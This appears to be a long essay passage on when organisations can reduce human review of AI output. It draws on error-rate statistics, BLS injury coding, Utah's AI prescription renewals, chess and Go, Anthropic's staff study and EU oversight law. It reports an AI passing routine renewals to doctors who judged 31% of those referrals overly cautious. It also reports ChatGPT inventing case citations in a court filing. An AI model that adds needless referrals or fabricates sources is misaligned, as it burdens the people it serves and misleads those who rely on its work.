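By the rule of three, if *n* random checks find no error, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A hundred clean checks put it below about 3%, and a thousand below about 0.3%.

The department's lawyers catch only 80% of errors, so they would find errors at a rate of 0.8 × *p*. The limit therefore rises to 3 / (0.8 × *n*), or 3.75/*n*.

Review costs more than it saves when the chance of error is below about 0.94%, as calculated earlier. Setting 3.75/*n* equal to that threshold gives *n* = 400, and checking that many contracts costs $6,000. The department handles more than 400 contracts in one working day, but it should draw the sample from several weeks.

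If an uncaught error cost $200,000, the threshold would fall to 0.0094%, or about one contract in 10,700. The department would need 40,000 clean checks, which would cover four months of contracts and cost $600,000.

The catch rate drops out of this calculation. With *c* for the cost of a check, *L* for the cost of an uncaught error and *r* for the catch rate, the limit is 3 / (*r* × *n*) and the threshold is *c* / (*r* × *L*). Setting them equal gives

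*n* = 3 × *L* / *c*

Careless lawyers find fewer of the AI's errors, but their checks are also worth less, so the two effects cancel when the department decides whether review is worth its price. If the lawyers caught only 10% of errors, 400 checks that found no errors would still show that their review wasn't worth $15 a contract, even though the AI could be wrong on as many as 7.5% of contracts. The department therefore needs to know the catch rate before it treats a clean sample as evidence that the AI is accurate.

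The contract AI as a whole would fail the test. At an error rate of 4%, the lawyers would expect to find about 13 errors in 400 contracts. The safest 4,000 contracts of the month are better candidates, since they contain only ten errors, a rate of 0.25%. But even this group has only a 45% chance of getting through 400 checks without the lawyers finding an error. A larger sample that allows a few errors is fairer to a good system and just as strict with a bad one:

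| Errors allowed | Checks needed | Chance that the safest group passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 45% |
| 1 | about 630 | 64% |
| 3 | about 1,030 | 84% |

The largest of these tests costs about $15,500. Leaving the safest group unread saves $44,000 a month, so the test would soon pay for itself. Managers have to choose the row in advance. If they start with 400 checks and extend the sample whenever they find an error, they give a bad system several chances to pass.

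### What a clean sample can miss

A sample describes the period it came from, so it can't rule out later drift. This is a particular problem for the 40,000 checks, because suppliers may change their templates during the four-month test. A new version of the model also makes the earlier checks much less informative.

A monthly audit sample reduces the risk. Suppose the department checks 400 of the safest 4,000 contracts each month and restores full review if it finds three or more errors. While the error rate stays at 0.25%, this rule will raise a false alarm about once in 21 months. If the rate rises to 2%, the first month's sample has a 95% chance of triggering full review. If it rises only to the 0.94% threshold, the chance is 58%, so a small deterioration may go unnoticed for a month or two. With these audits, the department's total monthly cost would be about $270,000, compared with $310,000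 for reading everything.

An AI can have a low average error rate and still often be wrong on a rare group of cases. For example, if 50 of the month's 10,000 contracts have an annex in a foreign language and the AI is wrong on half of them, a random sample of 400 would include only about two. Showing that this group's error rate is below the threshold would take 400 checks with no errors, which would require eight months of such contracts. It is cheaper to keep sending all 50 to a lawyer, for $750 a month.

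People may also change their behaviour once they know that nobody is reading. A supplier might notice that contracts on its old template come back approved within a minute, and move an unfavourable term into a schedule that the AI tends to overlook. The error rate from the test reflects little of this, because the supplier had less reason to try it while lawyers read every page. Random audits help because the supplier can't predict which contracts a lawyer will open. But if a trick works, the supplier can repeat it in every contract until an audit finds it.

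Correcting for the catch rate doesn't help with errors that no reviewer recognises. The 80% catch rate was measured on planted errors, which senior lawyers knew to be errors. If everyone in the department misreads a new regulation the same way the AI does, the catch rate for that mistake is zero, and no number of clean checks can show that it is rare. The department can find such mistakes only from outside evidence, such as disputes, court rulings and unexpected bills.

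### Injury reports at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has taken people off a large task, kept most of the automation for years and twice returned some of the work to people. Its annual survey of workplace injuries collects hundreds of thousands of written descriptions, which it has to convert into standard codes. In an example from Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, a sanitation worker slipped on a wet gym floor and broke his right arm. The codes record a janitor, a fracture, an arm, a fall and a floor.

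People assigned every code until the 2014 survey. The bureau then trained a model on reports that people had already coded, and let it assign a code only when its confidence passed a set threshold, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*. It started with occupation and added the other codes over the next five years. The bureau's yearly figures, in *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*, show how far this went. The last column here is the simple average of all six kinds of code:

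| Survey year | Occupation | Nature of injury | Event | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 2017 | 77% | 70% | 46% | 51% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 73% | 85% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 66% | 66% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 93% | 92% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 81% | 81% |

In the 2020 survey, the bureau sent every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to human coders, because such cases were new and common. The rule applied regardless of the model's confidence, which might have stayed high for a disease absent from the training data. The bureau then added the human-coded cases to that data, and the share of cases coded automatically rose above its earlier peak.

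The 2023 fall came instead from a new version of the bureau's injury classification. The bureau had to translate its old training data into the new version, and it knew the translation would be imperfect. The share of automated codes fell for all five items that use that classification, but rose from 83% to 89% for occupation, which has its own. The share fell because people had changed what counted as the right answer, not because the model had become worse at coding reports in general.

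These percentages show the share of the work the model did, not its accuracy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Note to Reviewer* cites a 2014 evaluation in which the computer's codes were as accurate as those of trained human coders, and sometimes more so. Because Measure both led the project and carried out the evaluation, the bureau was judging its own system. He told Nextgov in 2019 that the automation had worked "much better than we expected".

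### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying a staged withdrawal of human review in work where an error can injure someone. In January 2026 the state agreed to let an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The drugs treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

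Accounts of the review stages differ. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, reports that a doctor reviews renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach the pharmacy. It says doctors review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it is made. Fortune (2026) reports that the first stage covers 250 renewals in each category of medication. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a 10% sample, followed by random sampling in the third.

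By the rule of three, 250 reviews that found no errors would put the error rate below 1.2%, or below 1.5% if the doctors caught 80% of errors. The state would have that assurance about every category if the 250 applied to each one, but 250 patients in all might include only a handful who take a particular kind of drug.

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, they asked for more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. Either the first or the second doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

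The 97% figure is generous. The second doctor saw only the cases the first had questioned, and so could clear doubtful renewals but had no chance to challenge approved ones. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. On the other hand, a doctor's request for more information doesn't mean the renewal was wrong, and some disagreement between doctors is normal.

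A more basic limit is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a patient's kidney disease, the reviewer might not know about it either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the state should require access to patients' health records. It weighed the benefits against the information that doctors elsewhere normally have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is fair for deciding whether the AI is worse than current practice, but it doesn't reveal the errors that reviewers missed because they lacked information.

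The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. A Doctronic founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That might spare patients a delay, but the AI would then be approving cases it had previously referred. The earlier reviews of approved renewals would not cover those cases, so the company should start a new count of error-free reviews for them.

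In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. That answers the worry about immediate harm, but not what should happen when the reviews stop. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October the state's programme had grown to include pilots by other companies. The published results come from the stage with full review, so they can't yet show whether the AI stays safe without that review.

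### Sorting tasks before testing them

Injury coding and prescription renewal are both routine, yet a mistake has very different consequences. An organisation can sort its tasks by four criteria before it tests anything: criticality (how much harm an error does), accuracy (how often the AI is right), novelty (how far a case differs from earlier ones) and observability (how easily someone can see that a result is wrong). They might apply to three jobs as follows:

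| | Coding an injury report | Renewing a prescription | Approving an unusual acquisition contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Low: one wrong code barely changes a statistic | High: a patient may be harmed | High: an error may cost $200,000 or more |
| Accuracy | About equal to trained coders | Promising, but from a small trial | Unknown: too few similar cases to measure |
| Novelty | Usually low, but high in 2020 | Low for the drug, sometimes high for the patient | High |
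| Observability | High: a second coder can read the same report | Partial: the record may be incomplete | Low: a missing protection may not matter for years |
| Reasonable arrangement | AI decides, with audits and a human route for new cases | Full review until a large sample supports less | A lawyer decides, with help from AI |

The ratings and the bottom row are judgements, and another organisation could judge differently. Of the four criteria, better AI directly improves only accuracy. A more accurate model might be safe to use for renewing prescriptions without human review, but it would not make an acquisition contract less critical or its omissions easier to see.

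A task that fails this sorting can still use AI. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) proposes criteria for choosing among automation, augmentation and collaboration. For the acquisition contract, the AI could list possible problems while a lawyer decides.

### Keeping a way back

The Bureau of Labor Statistics could return its covid cases to people in 2020 because it still employed people who knew how to code them. Several US states were less prepared that year because their unemployment systems ran on COBOL, an old programming language that few new programmers learn. When 24 million workers lost their jobs, the states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep benefits running, according to *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (Price, 2026).

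No AI had replaced those programmers, so the case shows only how a skill can run out while the work still depends on it. Price fears that AI could have the same effect if employers close training programmes because they expect permanent automation, or if students avoid a profession they expect to disappear. He proposes that governments maintain a reserve of trained people for essential work.

Such a loss may happen without anyone deciding on it. People interviewed at 58 companies for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) described few layoffs but reduced hiring, though the companies were all Anthropic customers and may not be typical. A legal department that stops hiring junior lawyers can look well staffed for years, until its experienced lawyers begin to retire.

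Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. For the legal department, that assessment starts with how many lawyers it would need. At ten minutes a contract, auditing 400 contracts a month takes less than half of one lawyer's time. Restoring review of the safest 4,000 would take about four full-time lawyers, and reviewing all 10,000 would take about ten.

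If the department has no such reserve, its rule for restoring review needs another response, such as holding contracts until someone can read them. It can test the arrangement by switching the AI off for a day, counting how many contracts its lawyers finish, and then having a senior lawyer check a sample of their decisions.

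## Why the human role is treated as temporary

A staged withdrawal can justify taking lawyers off one group of contracts at a time, but the broader belief that human review will eventually disappear has other reasons behind it. Review is slow and expensive, machines have stopped needing human help before, and some AI companies aim for full automation. Organisations also tend to count what a system produces and overlook the work of correcting it, so the people who do that work look easier to remove than they are.

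### Cost and speed

The economic argument is that AI output keeps getting cheaper while lawyers' time does not. If the legal department reads every contract, its lawyers already account for $150,000 of the $310,000 monthly total. At a 4% error rate, each $15 check prevents an average of $64 in losses (0.04 × 0.8 × $2,000). On these figures, review ends once the error rate falls below the 0.94% threshold calculated earlier.

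But an organisation may give a more reliable system more important work. Suppose the error rate falls from 4% to 0.1%, and the department then trusts the AI with contracts on which an error costs $20,000. A check now prevents an average of $16 in losses, so it still just pays for itself. Even if the economic argument is right that review of a particular task will end, people may by then be reviewing other work.

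The argument also assumes that an organisation pays for its own errors. If customers bore 90% of each loss, a check would save the department only $6.40. A manager looking at the department's accounts would stop paying $15 for it, although it would still prevent $64 of harm.

Another reason to remove people is that agents have to wait for them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied the AI company's workforce and called human attention the bottleneck for what agents produce. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input. Employees also did more "meta-work", such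 as planning for agents, reviewing them and building dashboards to monitor them. This work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

The six-to-one ratio compares hours and doesn't measure results. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that the researchers added up the hours of agents running in parallel, left out waits of more than 30 minutes and assumed a 40-hour week for employees. They estimated meta-work by using an automatic classifier to sort 2,000 one-line chat summaries. The 22% is therefore a share of sessions with Claude, and the share of the working week could be higher or lower.

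If waits typically take up 80% of a session, an agent that worked instantly would shorten the session by only 20%, whereas removing the waits would shorten it by 80%. That gives a company a strong reason to remove approvals. But waiting agents cost little, and someone who directs ten of them can let nine wait while she deals with the tenth. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

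Hochstein also draws attention to the study's estimate of how long one person would need to read a week's output from their agents, at 250 words a minute:

| Group | Hours of reading | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

A week has only 168 hours, so the engineers can't be reading everything. Much of this text is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but someone still has to decide which parts matter.

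Outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, quotes the Yale social scientist Julián Posada as saying that the report reflects the perspective of a company that wants to sell shares. He added that no outside auditor had assessed it. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute found "bottleneck" a strange term. It implies that the agents' pace is normal and the people are too slow, but one could equally say that the agents produce more than their users can absorb.

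The study's evidence on output is better than a simple before-and-after comparison because the researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents with 74 who had not. The adopters produced more code afterwards, but they didn't adopt the agents at random times, and the company tripled in size within a year.

Some people at Anthropic draw a more hopeful conclusion from the need for human attention. Peter McCrory, who worked on the staff study, said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people give it, so human oversight is more valuable there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that if people do only 10% of a job, that 10% can expand to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive. This keeps everyone busy only if customers want ten times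 as much work. If demand for contracts tripled, the department would need 30% of the hours it did before. Fortune (2026) reports that a month later Amodei was arguing that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology.

### Chess and Go

Chess is the usual precedent for a human role that turned out to be temporary. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue computer, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a chess program. In 2005, an online tournament let people and computers compete in any combination. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, beating grandmasters who also had machines. Kasparov concluded in his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the amateurs had beaten stronger players and stronger computers by working with their machines in a better way.

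That advantage faded as chess programs improved. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, almost every game now ends in a draw. Few people still expect a human partner to improve on the best programs, although the draws don't prove that the person contributes nothing.

Still, people remained useful in chess for years after a computer beat the world champion. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people tended to make a stronger AI's results worse, but the chess amateurs had practised with their programs and learned the programs' weaknesses.

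In Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess, developers removed people from the training data as well. The first version of DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from games between strong human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules, as Silver and colleagues (2017) described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. It learned in a loop:

1. A neural network with random weights played against itself, searching ahead before each move.
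2. The program recorded which moves the search favoured and who won.
3. Training adjusted the network to predict both.
4. The improved network played more games, and the search became stronger.

Leaving out a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, training reduced this penalty:

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) × ln *p*(*a*)

*v* is the network's forecast of the result, and *z* is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For each possible move *a*, *p*(*a*) is the probability the network gave it and π(*a*) the probability the search gave it. *z* came from the rules and π from the program's own search, so nobody had to label anything.

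After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a similar network on human games. It predicted human experts' moves better, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within a day.

The legal department has nothing like *z*. A bad contract may not cause a dispute for years, and one that never does may still be bad. Paying lawyers $15 per contract to judge 4.9 million contracts would cost $73.5 million, and the department would need 41 years to receive that many. Developers could simulate suppliers and courts, but someone would have to show that the simulated courts rule as real ones do.

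The precedent is more relevant to work that a proof checker or good software tests can judge. Even in Go, though, people chose how to measure success. AlphaGo's training counted a half-point win the same as a large one, which makes sense in a tournament. A legal department might care a great deal whether a contract is good or barely acceptable.

### Companies that aim for full automation

Some companies intend to make human work unnecessary. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence, which the company was founded to develop safely, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this definition, a system that depends on frequent human correction is unfinished. The definition describes what a system can do, however, and an organisation could still require people to approve the results of a system that met it.

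Mechanize, a company that three former researchers at the forecasting institute Epoch AI started in 2025, explicitly aims to enable the full automation of all work. In its launch announcement, the company put the potential market at about $60 trillion a year, the total earnings of the world's workers. It builds simulated workplaces where an AI attempts office tasks, such as writing software, and a program grades the results.

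*The future of AI is already written* argues that full automation is inevitable. It notes that different societies have often invented the same things independently, which suggests that people have little control over the direction of technology. It also argues that competition punishes anyone who refuses a more productive method, because a company that keeps expensive workers out of principle will lose its customers to a cheaper rival.

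The competition argument holds only where automation is cheaper after counting the cost of errors. At a 4% error rate, a rival that dropped the $15 check would lose $64 per contract, unless it could pass that loss on to someone else. The founders could reply that AI will eventually make too few errors for the check to matter. That is a prediction about accuracy and the cost of mistakes, and the history of invention can't show whether it will hold for any particular task.

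Mechanize's own business also depends on people to invent realistic tasks and write graders that an AI can't fool. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that the company was offering software engineers $500,000 salaries to build its simulated workplaces. The founders presumably regard this dependence on people as temporary too, since an AI able to do all work could also build training environments.

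爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work in four years, compared with 28% among US workers generally. Anthropic's staff know the technology better and use it more. But many of them write code, which is easier to automate because it can be tested, so their forecast may not hold for lawyers or doctors.

### What organisations count

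Successful corrections barely show up in ordinary accounts. If lawyers read all 10,000 contracts, the department's budget shows the $150,000 spent on review but not the $640,000 in losses they prevented by catching 320 errors. A manager who ends the review sees the saving that month, but the losses come later, as disputes and unexpected bills, perhaps in another department's budget.

Measuring output can make this worse. A lawyer who approves a wrong verdict in two minutes adds one contract to the monthly total. If she investigates instead, she may finish fewer contracts that day than her colleagues, even though she has saved the company more money.

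The Anthropic staff study applied the usual measures to many kinds of work. To track productivity, the researchers counted code changes, database queries, contracts, sales, hires and processed invoices. To check code quality, they compared agent-written and human-written code from the same person, in the same month and the same part of the project. They found no difference in how often colleagues later deleted or reversed the code.

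That comparison is careful, but it can't isolate the agents' reliability. If engineers corrected the agents' code before adding it to the project, the result measures the agents and the engineers together. To separate the two, the company would need to record what the agents first produced and what the engineers changed.

The MIT IPC report *Humans in the Loop* (2026), which draws on more than 50 organisations, finds that these benefits vary widely and are hard to measure when employees choose their own uses for AI.

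Properly measuring how well people correct the AI wouldn't always favour keeping them. If the legal department planted errors and recorded why lawyers overrule the AI, it might find that they catch only 10% of the errors. Each $15 check would then prevent only $8 in losses. The lack of such measurements is a reason not to dismiss reviewers on the basis of output figures, but it isn't evidence that a particular review is worth paying for.

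### New tasks at the edge of automation

Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, an anthropologist and a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, argue that automation keeps creating new work for people as it removes old work. In *Ghost Work* (2019), they describe an Uber driver whose selfie doesn't match the photo on file because he has shaved his beard. The software can't confirm that he is the same man, so it sends both pictures to a worker elsewhere, who compares them while the driver waits and without the passenger's knowledge.

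Gray and Suri call this "the paradox of automation's last mile". Once software can handle the common cases, companies use it for more ambitious tasks, which produce new exceptions. Software may later learn to recognise a man without his beard, but by then people are handling cases that didn't exist before. Hochstein makes a similar point about Anthropic's meta-work, drawing on decades of safety research. Automation, on this account, changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. The maritime organisation that Grønsund and Aanestad studied likewise created new auditing roles after introducing an algorithm.

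A rule from queueing theory, called Little's law, helps to show what this argument needs. If new kinds of human task appear at a steady rate λ, and each lasts an average time *T* before a machine takes it over, then the number of kinds that exist at any moment is

*N* = λ × *T*

Suppose ten new kinds of task appear each year and people do each kind for five years. At any time, people will be doing 50 kinds, so there is always human work even though each kind is temporary. If AI learns to take over new kinds within six months, the number falls to five, unless new kinds also start to appear ten times as fast.

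In the past that Gray and Suri describe, *T* was often long because engineers had to collect data and build a new system for each task. A general-purpose model may be able to attempt a new task on the day it appears. Their argument explains why earlier predictions of full automation failed, but it can't guarantee that λ will rise enough to offset a shorter *T*. It also counts kinds of tasks rather than workers, and a new kind of task might employ three people or ten thousand.

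Another argument for a lasting human role is that people have to supply the standard for checking work, however accurate the checker becomes. A checker can only compare a result with a standard, and a standard serves someone's purpose, such as limiting how much risk a company takes. Contracts alone can't settle how much risk the owners should accept.

A director would still have the authority to make a choice even if an AI could learn these preferences from past decisions and predict her answer better than her own lawyers can. If she decided next year to take fewer risks, her decision would make the AI's prediction wrong. People can also change the right answer for a whole field at once, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics did when it adopted a new injury classification.

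This argument supports a permanent human role, but the role may not involve much work. A page of risk policy that the directors revise once a year might be enough for millions of contracts. The role can also become a formality if an AI drafts the policy and a busy director approves it without reading it.

### Two futures of verification

If production becomes nearly free, checking becomes the main limit on knowledge work. Hua (2026), in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, calls this the verification bottleneck and distinguishes two futures for verification, as a human practice or as an automated chain. The paper is about the decline of the keyboard, but the distinction applies well beyond that subject.

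For human practice, Hua proposes tools to help people check. These tools would link each claim to its evidence, show which parts a person or a machine contributed, pause at points where a reader should think critically, and keep a lasting record of earlier checks. In an automated chain, a program might look up the cited clauses, a second model might reread the contract, and a third model might compare the results with company policy.

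For the legal department, the two futures would look roughly like this:

| | Human practice | Automated chain |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges a contract | A lawyer with better tools | Programs and models |
| What people do | Read and question each verdict | Set standards, audit samples and settle disputes |
| Lawyers needed for 10,000 contracts a month | About ten | Less than one for an audit of 400 |
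| Lawyers needed for 100,000 contracts a month | About 100 | The same for the audit |
| Main weakness | People run out of time and attention | Every checker may miss the same errors |

The audit can stay the same size because the precision of a random sample depends mostly on the number of items in it. A sample of 400 contracts estimates the overall error rate almost as well for 100,000 contracts as for 10,000. People would then read 0.4% of the contracts, down from 4%. They would still need extra samples for unusual groups, and the number of disputes would probably grow with the number of contracts.

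The chain's weakness is harder to remove by adding more checkers. Suppose that no automated checker can detect 40 of the month's 400 errors, and that each checker independently catches 80% of the rest. Three checkers would leave about 43 errors. A hundred would cost $80,000 a month and still leave 40. A lawyer with outside information might catch some of those 40, but probably not if she learned to read contracts from the same AI.

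The two futures can coexist. Routine contracts suit the chain, and a lawyer can still read an unusual acquisition agreement herself. Better checkers will probably move more work into the chain, but people can measure its accuracy only against answers from outside it.

### What happens to the people

People who label data can directly train their own replacements. In September 2025, Wired reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, had laid off more than 200 people who rated and improved the answers of Google's AI. Internal documents suggested that the company was using the raters' work to train a system to rate answers automatically. Some of the workers were also disputing their pay and conditions, so automation may not have been the only reason for the layoffs.

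The same month, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had laid off about 500 general data workers, roughly a third of its annotation team. xAI said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. This is close to what Gray and Suri would predict, since the company still needed human judgement but of a different kind. The new specialist jobs are little help to general annotators without a specialist's degree.

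Employees may have a better chance of moving to new work than contractors do. In the spring of 2026, a product design team at Anthropic began using AI to write the short texts on the company's website, including the greetings in its chatbot. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the team then moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. A fast-growing company has more roles to move people into than most employers do. Still, Anthropic found in an earlier study that some of its engineers wondered whether they would eventually automate themselves out of a job.

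Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, reports that two-thirds of the 58 companies in Anthropic's *Working with AI* were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. About a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who resigned. Contractors, especially those abroad, were affected first, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*. Counting only layoffs of American employees would therefore miss much of AI's effect on employment.

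One of the companies introduced an agent to check documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Another decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could query its databases with AI. Neely objects that junior analysts learn what to question in the results by writing and defending such queries.

Anthropic says that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it. One interviewee, quoted in the headline of *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026), said the company tried to "shift people’s jobs toward the tasks that AI can’t yet accomplish". The word "yet" implies that the new jobs may be temporary too.

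The researchers chose the companies for variety, so the results can't give a rate for the whole economy. Hiring can also fall for reasons other than AI. Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University told the Guardian that job markets exposed to AI had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT appeared. Some employers may be crediting AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

The prospect of replacement may affect the quality of the work. A lawyer who knows that explaining her corrections helps to train her successor has a reason not to explain them. Without those explanations, the department lacks the information it needs to tell a misread clause from a commercial exception. 腾讯科技 quotes the staff study's warning that an anxious workforce does not do its best work. An employer who wants honest corrections could promise the people making them a share of the savings or another job.

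## Where law and responsibility call for a person

A law or professional rule may require an organisation to keep people on a task even when it has good evidence that it could take them off. The legal department can stop reading routine supplier contracts when it chooses, but a bank that scores loan applicants has less freedom, as does a lawyer who files a brief in court.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

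The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that supplies such a system must enable the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
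- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each result. By Baum and Laux's test, someone who watches a system and can stop it is on the loop, and that may be enough for many systems. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, because nobody may act on an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This puts both of them in the loop. The double check does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

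The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisation must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that the overseer must catch. Naito points out that such rules presuppose reviewers who have the capacity to examine everything they approve, however much there is. The Act obliges member states to set penalties for breaking its rules, so McClune (2026) goes too far in complaining, in *AI's human in the loop means you*, that nobody specifies how to do the job or how to enforce the duty. But an inspector can much more easily confirm that a stop button exists than that the overseer would know when to press it.

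*Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the Act's main list of high-risk uses, which includes a good deal of knowledge work, such as sorting job applications, grading students, scoring creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits and examining asylum claims. The list doesn't mention reviewing commercial contracts, so the legal department's AI would normally fall outside Article 14. That could change if the department used it to decide on employees' terms or promotions.

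Whether a legal tool is covered depends on who uses it and when. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page gives examples from the courts. An AI that drafts a judgment for a judge is high-risk. An AI can qualify for an exemption if it compares the judge's own finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft seems to have missed, because it only improves work a person has already done. It loses the exemption if it suggests how to answer those questions.

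None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start for the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them less than a month beforehand. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, the dates are:

| High-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
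| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI covered by EU product-safety law, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already in use and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without such a change |

A private company that starts using a hiring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes the system's design may never have to meet Article 14.

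### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies only when a decision is based solely on automated processing of personal data and has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

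Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

A ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), made it riskier for an organisation to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. A bank had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. The agency disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued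 that its customers made the decisions.

The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though a later step takes place at the bank. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It also reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law, because the bank might have a duty to explain the score but would lack the information, and SCHUFA, which has the information, would have no such duty.

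The ruling concerned two separate companies. The court did not decide whether the same reasoning applies to an employee who confirms her own employer's AI decisions, although the worry about evasion is similar. It also did not define "strongly", which is hard to measure from outcomes. The legal department's attentive lawyers follow the contract AI on 96.8% of contracts, close to the 100% expected from lawyers who never read anything. A court would struggle to tell the two groups apart by counting agreements, and would need evidence of how the lawyers reached their decisions.

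Article 22 may also change. The Commission's wider reform package included a proposal to weaken it, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, but a draft compromise among member states left that proposal out. The GDPR amendments were still under negotiation after the AI Act's new dates took effect in July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case.

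### A lawyer's duty to check citations

Professional rules make a particular person answer for the result, whatever tool produced it. A lawyer who files a brief vouches for the cases it cites. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's lawsuit in Alabama, one of the defence lawyers used ChatGPT to add citations to two motions, and some of the cases did not exist. In July 2025, federal judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded three lawyers from the firm Butler Snow, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. Two of the three had not used ChatGPT but had let the motions be filed under their names without checking the citations.

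The judge considered a fine too weak to deter others. Her sanctions seem harsh for a few wrong references, but any of the three could have searched for the cases in a legal database within minutes and taken out the ones that weren't there.

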